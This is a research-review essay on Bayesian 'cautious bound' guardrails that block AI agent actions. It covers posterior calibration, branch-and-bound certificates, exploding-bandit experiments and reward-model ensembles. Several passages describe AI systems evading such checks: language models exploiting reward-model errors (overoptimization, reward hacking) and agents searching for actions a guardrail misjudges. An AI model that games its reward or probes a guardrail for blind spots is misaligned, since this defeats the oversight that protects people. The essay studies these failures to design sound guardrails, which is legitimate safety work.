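Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that coverage matters more than closeness to the exact posterior when wrongly excluding a parameter value has serious consequences. They compare an approximation that is too narrow with one that is too wide. A classifier trained to distinguish each one's samples from exact posterior samples does equally well on both, so they are equally accurate by that measure, but only the narrow one excludes plausible parameter values. The wide one is also preferable for a guardrail, because excluding a plausible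 hypothesis could mean missing the most pessimistic one.

### How often are trained posteriors overconfident?

Hermans and colleagues tested neural and older methods on seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue and colliding black holes. They trained the methods on 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network for all data sets, they measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few training simulations, but using many did not guarantee good coverage.

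These problems had at most three parameters to infer. Evaluating one amortized method on the common problems still took about 200 days of processor time, and methods that had to repeat the procedure for each data set took about 2,800. The computation needed to find the credible regions on a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so this form of the test would not scale to a theory of a factory.

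Overconfidence can be much more severe than a few percentage points. *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) tested a different kind of approximation, a variational fit to regression models with many possible predictors. In simulations based on economic growth data, 95 per cent intervals contained the truth only about 2 per cent of the time. A correction applied after fitting raised this to about 91 per cent. In simulations based on crime data, the fitted distribution always put all its weight on zero and the intervals never contained the truth, but the correction raised coverage to 94.8 per cent.

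The simplest way to make neural posteriors more conservative is to average the posteriors of separately trained networks. In tests by Hermans and colleagues, averaging five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave better coverage than a typical single network, though the average could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resampling of the simulations did not always help. Another way is to recalibrate a network after training. If its 99 per cent regions contain the truth only 95 per cent of the time, developers can use those as its 95 per cent regions.

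Delaunoy describes a method called balancing, which changes how a classifier is trained. The classifier learns to distinguish parameters paired with data they generated from parameters paired with unrelated data, and its output determines how much the data raise or lower each parameter's prior weight. Balancing penalizes the classifier unless its average output on the matched pairs and its average output on the mismatched pairs add up to 1. Delaunoy and colleagues proved that a balanced classifier is, in a certain average sense, less confident than the ideal one, and in their experiments the resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or too cautious. When a simulator requires so much computation that it can be run only a few times for training, Delaunoy instead uses Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about the network's own parameters.

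A network can pass these tests without learning anything from the data. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly balanced, and the posterior it implies is the prior. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, point out that the prior is also perfectly calibrated, and show how training can stall near such a result. One part of the network summarizes the data and another turns the summary into a posterior. If the summary contains no information about some parameter, the second part learns to ignore the summary's numbers for that parameter, and the first part then gets almost no signal to improve them.

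A guardrail that relies on a stalled network could miss a theory that the evidence strongly supports. If the theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and the data raise its weight to one half, a stalled network that returns the prior will still draw it only about once in a million samples. Olischläger and colleagues improve training by making the summary predict averages of the parameters. This approach helped in their experiments, but it may do little to recover a theory with a weight of 0.01.

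### Good average coverage and one rare theory

A 95 per cent coverage test would not detect the loss of Theory 3, because the smallest set of theories with at least 95 per cent of the exact posterior consists of Theories 1 and 2. A network that has lost Theory 3 produces the same set.

Testing regions that should contain almost all the weight would reveal smaller omissions, but would take far more simulations. By the same arithmetic as for plain sampling, it takes about 300 million simulations without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a network's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. In 5,000 simulations, the number used in the coverage study, a theory with a prior of 10⁻⁶ has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being the true one even once.

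Such a test also averages over simulated data sets, while a guardrail has to evaluate actions using one real data set. Hermans and colleagues state that coverage in expectation does not guarantee the quality of any single posterior, though they note that some tests estimate coverage near a given observation.

Developers could test specific theories instead. The result behind the stopping rule holds for each possible true theory separately. If the data come from Theory 3, its exact posterior weight stays at or above δ times its prior in at least 1 − δ of histories. With equal priors and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.017. A developer could simulate 100 histories from Theory 3 and count how many times the network's weight falls below the threshold. With an exact posterior, this should happen in about five histories at most. If the network never proposes the theory, it would happen in all 100.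 The developer chooses the dangerous theory, so the test doesn't depend on a rare event occurring by chance. However, it can only cover theories that someone can write down or generate, and the real data may still differ from the simulated histories.

### Repeated draws and agreement

One can also estimate how complete a search is from how often it finds new hypotheses. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimated the total probability of the unseen hypotheses as the share of draws that produced a hypothesis seen exactly once. If 1,000 draws include 20 hypotheses that each appeared once, the hypotheses not yet found have an estimated total probability of 2 per cent.

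This estimates how much probability the sampler gives to theories it has not yet produced, which equals the unseen posterior weight only if the sampler is exact. A collapsed sampler that only alternates between Theories 1 and 2 soon stops producing anything new, so the estimate falls to zero even though 1 per cent of the posterior is missing. Exact draws would avoid this problem, but the program would still need about 300 million fresh draws, all landing on theories it had already examined, to be 95 per cent confident that the unseen weight is below 10⁻⁸.

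Comparing independently trained samplers can reveal some omissions. Suppose two samplers each find 100 dangerous theories, and 80 of them are the same. If every theory is equally easy to find and the samplers' misses are independent, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. The samplers have found 120 between them, so about five remain unfound.

But samplers with similar designs and training tend to miss the same theories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated remainder too small. Grosse and colleagues report the computer scientist Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can confidently give similar estimates of the evidence that are all far from the true value. Disagreement is more informative, because when only one sampler finds a plausible theory, we know the others missed it.

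### Proving that no dangerous theory remains

With a proof that no worse plausible hypothesis was missed, one would not have to guess how often a search fails. In his February 2024 essay, Bengio suggests that a neural network could construct such a proof, for example as a branch-and-bound certificate. He credits this approach to his collaborator David Dalrymple and cites Dalrymple's research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

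Branch and bound divides the theories into regions and rules out whole regions at once. For each region, the program computes upper limits on the score of any theory in it and on the harm any such theory predicts. It can discard the region if either limit is low enough. Otherwise it splits the region and tries again. If it finds a plausible theory that predicts too much harm, it stops and blocks the action.

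Suppose the factory now proposes a diluted form of the solvent, and each theory also describes possible impurities, valves and pipes, so every region contains millions of complete theories. The guardrail blocks actions with a harm above 0.3 and treats theories with a weight below α = 0.005 as implausible. The program has already found a theory with a score of 90, so the evidence is at least 90. Any theory with a score below 0.005 × 90 = 0.45 therefore has a weight below α.

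| Region | Highest possible score | Highest possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent does not react | 90 | 0.01 | discard: too little harm |
| Solvent reacts | 9 | 1 | split |
| Reacts, no toxic impurity | 9 | 0.2 | discard: too little harm |
| Reacts, toxic impurity | 0.6 | 1 | split |
| Reacts, impurity in under a tenth of batches | 0.6 | 0.28 | discard: too little harm |
| Reacts, impurity in at least a tenth of batches | 0.02 | 1 | discard: implausible |

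The limit of 0.28 assumes that an impure batch always causes harm and a pure one causes it with probability 0.2 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28). The limit of 0.02 comes from the factory's purity tests, which would probably have detected a common impurity. The four discarded regions cover every theory in the class, so no theory with a weight of 0.005 or more predicts a probability of harm above 0.28. If the true theory is in the class and has a prior of at least 0.1, this bound holds with 95 per cent confidence.

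The proof needed only a lower bound on the evidence, P(D), which any theory already found can provide. Branch and bound can also supply the upper bound the stopping rule needs. A region's total score is at most its prior weight times the highest likelihood that any theory in it gives the data. Adding these bounds for the unexamined regions to the scores already found gives an upper bound on P(D). The program can leave out regions whose harm is provably below the harm limit, because it doesn't matter if the true theory is in one of them. It can allow the action once the remaining regions together hold less than δP(i*) of the weight, provided every theory it examined is also below the harm limit.

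### Which classes of theories allow this?

It is hard to find limits that hold for every theory in a region and are still low enough to be useful. Such limits can be found when theories are built from a modest number of parts with known effects, as in a small Bayesian network or a chemical model with a few rates in known ranges. The program can then bound the likelihood by giving each part its most favourable value. Engineers use branch and bound in a similar way to prove properties of small neural networks, for example that no slight change to an image alters the label the network gives it.

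More data can loosen the upper bound on the likelihood. A simple way to compute this bound for a region of hypotheses is to take the highest probability that any hypothesis in the region gives each observation, then multiply these probabilities together. Different hypotheses may give the highest probability to different observations, so the product can exceed the likelihood of every hypothesis in the region. If each factor is 1 per cent too high, the product over 1,000 observations is about 21,000 times too high. The program then has to split the region into much smaller parts before it can discard them.

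When theories are arbitrary computer programs, useful limits may not exist, because no general procedure can determine what every program with a given beginning will do. One limit always holds, since no likelihood exceeds 1, but it is extremely loose. If the best theory found gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the remaining programs could outweigh it until their combined prior falls below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Reaching that point by listing programs would require listing roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

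The complexity results for Bayesian networks suggest the same, since in general there is no known short proof that no better explanation exists. A certificate can therefore be exponentially large even when a neural network chooses well where to split.

Dalrymple's approach belongs to a wider programme called guaranteed safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as unsafe, and a verifier that checks actions against both. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open question whether and how that programme can be realized, and they offer no certificate for a rich class of theories. LawZero's 2026 guardrail relies on the posterior average, so it does not use a certificate either. The documented evidence for certificates therefore still comes from small, structured problems.

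### Certificate or search?

If time runs out, a search returns the worst theory it has found so far, which may predict far less harm than the worst plausible one, while an unfinished certificate still gives an upper limit on the harm in each unresolved region. If the program in the example had stopped after the first split, its bound would have been 1 and the guardrail would have blocked the solvent. A certificate also protects against an agent that looks for actions on which the search fails, because the proof covers every theory in the class whichever action the agent proposes.

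The network that constructs the proof does not have to be reliable, because a separate checker can confirm that the final regions cover all the theories and that each limit is correct. A bad choice of splits wastes time but does not make the result false. Until new data arrive, the program can also reuse the limits on the scores, which do not depend on the action, and recompute only the limits on harm for each new action.

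The main danger is that developers will shrink the class of theories until a proof becomes possible. If the true theory involves a reaction that the chemical model leaves out, even a correct proof about that model won't cover the reaction, whereas a search over a richer class might have found it. I expect this loss to outweigh the benefit of a proof for an open-ended system, but a proof may be practical for a machine whose physics engineers already model well.

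A guardrail can use both methods by searching first and attempting a proof only for actions that the search doesn't rule out. Where no proof is possible, developers can at least test the search by planting known dangerous theories and counting how many it finds without being told about them. Finding 300 out of 300 would give 95 per cent confidence that the search misses fewer than 1 per cent of theories like those, though a theory that nobody thought to plant may be much harder to find.

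## What have experiments shown so far?

Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious bound on a small problem they call the exploding bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each choice gives a random reward. In this version, a reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The agent's goal is to get high rewards, which conflicts with safety, as a user's wish for profit might.

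### The exploding bandit

The bandit has ten arms, and each arm has some of ten possible features. A vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. At the start of each episode, the program draws the arms' features and the vector at random. The agent sees the features but not the vector. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible vectors is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. Every reward is evidence about the vector, and therefore about the other arms.

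An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward but does not always choose the best one. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one arm as another if the first arm's expected reward is 2 higher.

The explosion threshold is about 4.1, which is the best arm's average reward, averaged over random episodes. At this threshold, an arm explodes on about 2 per cent of pulls if its average reward is 2, about 13 per cent if it is 3, and about 45 per cent if it is 4.

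Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails. Each one blocks any arm whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten arms.

| Guardrail | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Product rule (Proposition 3.3) | Prediction of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm |
| Credible set (Proposition 4.5) | Highest prediction in the credible set |
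| Posterior average | Average prediction, weighted by posterior weight |
| "Cheating" guardrail | Prediction of the true theory |

The last guardrail is only a benchmark, because it uses the true theory, which a real guardrail does not know. The experiment did not meet the conditions of the product rule's theorem, because the agent's choices affect the data and different vectors can describe the same rewards.

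### Deaths and rewards

The researchers averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes at different values of C and α. Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died many times at C = 0.1, because small risks accumulate over an episode. A 10 per cent risk at every step would kill the agent in about 93 per cent of full-length episodes. At C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail allows arms with an average reward of up to 2, and 25 pulls of such an arm cause an explosion about a third of the time.

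The posterior average had no deaths when C was small and frequent deaths when C was larger. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The credible-set guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent eventually died too early to benefit. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at larger values of C. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

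The overcaution at low α follows from the design. Before the first pull, all theories have equal weight, so any α up to 1/1,024 puts all of them in the credible set, including the theory that every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, only arms with two features or fewer fall within a limit of 0.1. In about 57 per cent of episodes, none of the ten arms has that few, so the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

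Yet the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below about 0.00098, because its guaranteed confidence is 1 − 1,024α. At α = 0.0001, that confidence is about 90 per cent. The product rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α. This is also unsurprising, because when all the weights are equal, the theory with the largest product predicts the most harm.

The experiment gives the posterior average an advantage. The program drew the true vector from the same uniform prior that the guardrails used, so the average was correctly calibrated over many episodes. The cautious bound is most useful when the true theory starts with much less weight than its rivals, which could not happen here.

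### Underestimating the dangerous arms

In another test, an agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no deaths. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees.

But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm when α was large. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous actions.

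Both results are possible because most arms are fairly safe. A random arm has an average reward of 3 or less about 78 per cent of the time. An estimate could therefore be too low for every arm with an average of 4 or more and still be high enough in 78 per cent of cases.

A large α also leaves few theories in the credible set. At α = 0.1, the set contains ten of the 1,024 theories before the first pull, and which ten depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. A dangerous arm gives an unusually high reward, and a set that small may contain no theory that predicts such a high reward. An agent seeking reward will tend to choose dangerous arms as it learns which arms give the most. Evaluations of guardrails should therefore report failures on dangerous actions separately.

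Bengio describes the experiment as a toy setting that allows exact Bayesian calculations. With 1,024 theories, a program can compute the weight and predicted harm of every one and take the maximum, so none of these underestimates came from a failed search. The experiment therefore tests the bound, but not whether approximate inference can find the most pessimistic plausible theory.

### Taking the worst of five reward models

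The closest evidence about approximate search comes from systems that use the worst prediction of a small ensemble. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. If they optimize too hard against it, the predicted reward keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. The language model finds responses that the reward model misjudges, much as an agent might find actions that a guardrail misjudges. Using the lowest reward predicted by any of several models is equivalent to using the highest predicted harm.

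Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained network, changing only the random seed. A much larger "gold" model, with 7 billion parameters, provided the true reward and labelled the training data. In some tests, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

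The experiment compared three ways of combining the five models' reward predictions: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward. The cautious bound similarly holds if at least one theory in the set predicts as much harm as the true theory does.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With n as high as 12,500, the researchers saw no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's minimum prediction or penalized disagreement among its members. They did see it when they used the mean and the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

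Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further from its starting point. In that setting, taking the minimum across reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

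Four or five members did noticeably better than three, but five did little better than four. These results don't show that five members are enough for a guardrail, because five draws from a posterior would rarely include a theory with a weight of 0.01, and the scores in these tests were averages, which would barely reflect the omission.

### Human preferences and different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times for each task. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

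The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but like the theories about the solvent, they disagreed about new cases. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

The table shows how often the response chosen by the largest reward models beat one from the original language model, as judged by an even bigger reward model.

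| How the program scores each response | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean of five | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, minimum of five | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum of five | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and different pretraining helped more than using the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally worse than the other rules, although on summaries it did slightly better than the mean when the reward models were smaller. These win rates measure typical quality, so they do not show whether the minimum would be better at preventing rare disasters, which matters more for a guardrail.

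Reinforcement learning was a harder test, and the ensemble reduced the harm from stronger optimization but did not prevent it. On summaries, with the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model tenfold lowered the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single reward model. For the median of five reward models with different pretraining, the score fell from −0.35 to −0.87.

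### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that all the members shared. In the assistant task, about half the replies became lists when the language model was trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its members. In the preference data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Taking the minimum score cannot prevent such failures, because every member gives the bad response a high score.

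The researchers suggest that the language model had moved into a region far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. Measuring disagreement between the reward models would also not reveal the error in such a region.

Shared errors have the same effect as a missing mode. We can treat each reward model as a draw from a distribution over possible reward models, which depends on the pretraining, the preference data and the training method. If that distribution gives almost no weight to models that would recognize the bad response, more draws are unlikely to help. Suppose each model in an ensemble of five overlooks half of all dangers. If the misses are independent, all five models overlook the same danger only about 3 per cent of the time. But if every model overlooks the same fifth of all dangers for a common reason, adding models cannot reduce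 the missed share below 20 per cent.

Ensembles helped when their members made different errors. In the summarization test, choosing the best of 64 responses raised the predicted reward by about 2.2 points when scored by the model used to choose them. The gain was 2.0 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.7 when scored by models with different pretraining, so members with different pretraining were better at detecting exaggerated scores.

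The choice of judge matters for the same reason. The main judge was larger than the reward models but was trained on the same preference data. Scoring with a separate language model not trained on those data revealed more overoptimization. A guardrail's developers could likewise miss failures if they checked its search with a network trained on the same data.

### Later work on reward ensembles

Later researchers made ensembles more efficient, often by letting the members share more weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network several small output layers and reports that this worked as well as a full ensemble while using less time and memory. But a review of related work in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separate adapters (small sets of additional weights inside the network) were more effective than members that differed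 only in their output layers. Sharing most of the network saves time and memory but gives the members more errors in common.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It derives a reward from each member of an ensemble, treats these as independent estimates of the true reward, and uses the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues had cautioned that worst-case methods based only on the limited preference examples ignore uncertainty from pretraining.

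*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training, which keeps a model closer to its original behaviour, can amplify reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) when the model later learns from new interactions. This contradicts a common assumption that such training makes later learning safer. The method studied was conservative because of its training objective, not because it took an ensemble's minimum, so the result is not direct evidence against worst-of-ensemble methods. It does suggest testing a cautious method under the conditions in which it will run, including any further learning by the agent.

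### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try new actions. One approach first trains a model to predict the results of actions, then trains the agent on that model's predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent may exploit situations the model predicts poorly, making even a slightly wrong model dangerous.

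A method called MOPO addresses this with an ensemble of models that each predict a range of outcomes. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, MOPO measures uncertainty by the widest range that any member predicts. It then trains the agent on

r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where r̂ is the ensemble's average predicted reward for action a in state s, u is the uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. One uncertain member is therefore enough to make an action less attractive. Another method, MOReL, uses the disagreement between members' predictions and treats actions with too much disagreement as leading to a bad final state.

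Both signals fail if every member makes the same confident mistake. If all the models wrongly predict that the solvent is inert, their ranges are narrow and they agree, so neither method penalizes using it. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty better than several alternatives, but acknowledges that the estimates may be inaccurate in situations the data barely cover. Its method trains several policies with different degrees of pessimism and chooses among them based on the state. A guardrail could similarly use a smaller α for actions with higher stakes.

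*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalizing each step separately overlooks how uncertainty about the world's dynamics affects the total reward over a long period. It treats the whole dynamics model as uncertain, which is closer to the theories in the cautious bound.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) is closer still. It trains 100 models independently on the same data and keeps a probability for each, initially equal. During training, the program draws a smaller active ensemble from this pool. Reweighting only changes the probabilities of models already in the pool. Even 100 exact posterior draws can easily miss a theory with a weight of 0.01, and networks trained on the same data may share errors that make a miss much more likely.

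### Checking every candidate causal graph

A limited search found no published test of the cautious bound with an approximate sampler, or with a language model proposing the hypotheses. Two papers from 2026 come close, with methods that allow an action only if it is acceptable under every candidate causal graph. A causal graph shows which variables affect which others, so each graph is a partial theory of what the action will do.

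*CIVeX* (2026) checks actions that language-model agents propose, such as restarting a service or changing a database. It computes a lower confidence limit on the action's benefit under each candidate graph, and allows the action only if every limit is at least zero. If the true graph is among the candidates and the method's other assumptions hold, the probability that it executes a harmful action is at most a chosen error rate. Adding candidates does not weaken this guarantee, because each extra graph can only block more actions. In the accompanying benchmark, actions with the same name help in some contexts and do harm in others, so a verifier cannot succeed by judging names.

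*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) uses a rule that permits an action only if every causal graph the method has retained predicts a benefit. If the benefit under each graph is known exactly, a permitted action can fail to help only when the method has dropped the true graph, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of dropping that graph. The bound for an approximate guardrail needs a similar term for the probability that its search missed the relevant theory.

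Both guarantees bound the joint probability that the system acts and causes harm, which is different from the probability of harm once it acts. A verifier that allows one action in 100 would satisfy a joint bound of 1 per cent even if every action it allowed were harmful.

Both methods check every graph they retain, so they do not test how reliably a sampler finds the most pessimistic theory when there are too many plausible theories to check.

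### The smallest informative test

A direct test needs a problem small enough to enumerate exactly but large enough for a search to fail. The exploding bandit would work with some changes. With 20 features instead of 10, it would have about a million theories, which a computer can still list easily. Each feature could have a 10 per cent prior chance of paying instead of 50 per cent, which would make some theories far less probable than others. A theory with four paying features would then have a prior of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and covering it with 95 per cent confidence would require an α below about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

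For each history of rewards and each arm, the program would first compute the exact bound by checking every theory. It would then run each search method with the same budget, such as 10,000 theories, or about 1 per cent of the total.

| Search method | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Exact draws from the posterior | Their failure rate is known, so they reveal mistakes in the test itself |
| Worst prediction of five trained networks | Resembles current ensemble methods |
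| GFlowNets with and without better exploration | Shows whether finding more modes improves the bound |
| Harm-tilted sampling | Shows whether steering finds rare dangerous theories |
| Language model proposing theories | Shows whether general knowledge helps the search |

The main result would be the share of dangerous actions that each search wrongly allows because it estimates a bound below the limit when the exact bound is above it. The researchers should report this share separately for different weights of the theory that sets the exact bound. Posterior draws can be used to check the figures, since 10,000 draws should miss a theory with a weight of 10⁻⁴ about 37 per cent of the time. GFlowNet benchmarks count modes but do not measure this kind of failure.

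Enumeration would also distinguish two causes of underestimated harm. If the exact bound is below the true harm, the credible set has excluded the true theory, so a better search would not help. If the exact bound is high enough but the estimate is too low, the search has failed.

The ordinary bandit may be too easy for a steered search, because adding one paying feature at a time gradually raises the predicted harm. A second version could include theories in which an arm explodes only if it has a particular pair of features. With 12 features and at most one dangerous pair, there are about 274,000 theories. Arms that lack one of the two features would give no sign of the danger, so a search could not reach the right pair by following small increases in predicted harm.

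Each search should also be tested against an agent that tries to get past it. The agent could examine 1,000 arms and choose the one with the highest expected reward among those the guardrail allows. Comparing the agent's choices with randomly chosen arms would show whether optimization makes failures more common.

The researchers could describe the features to the language model as ingredients and ask which ingredients or combinations might cause an explosion. The program would calculate the weight and predicted harm of each proposal, so the model would not have to evaluate its own hypotheses. Running the test with both familiar ingredients and meaningless labels would show how much the model relies on prior knowledge of hazards.

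Repeating the test with 12, 16, 20 and 24 features would show how much more computation the method needs as features are added. Each added feature doubles the number of theories. If the search budget must also double with each feature to keep the same failure rate, the method scales no better than listing every theory.
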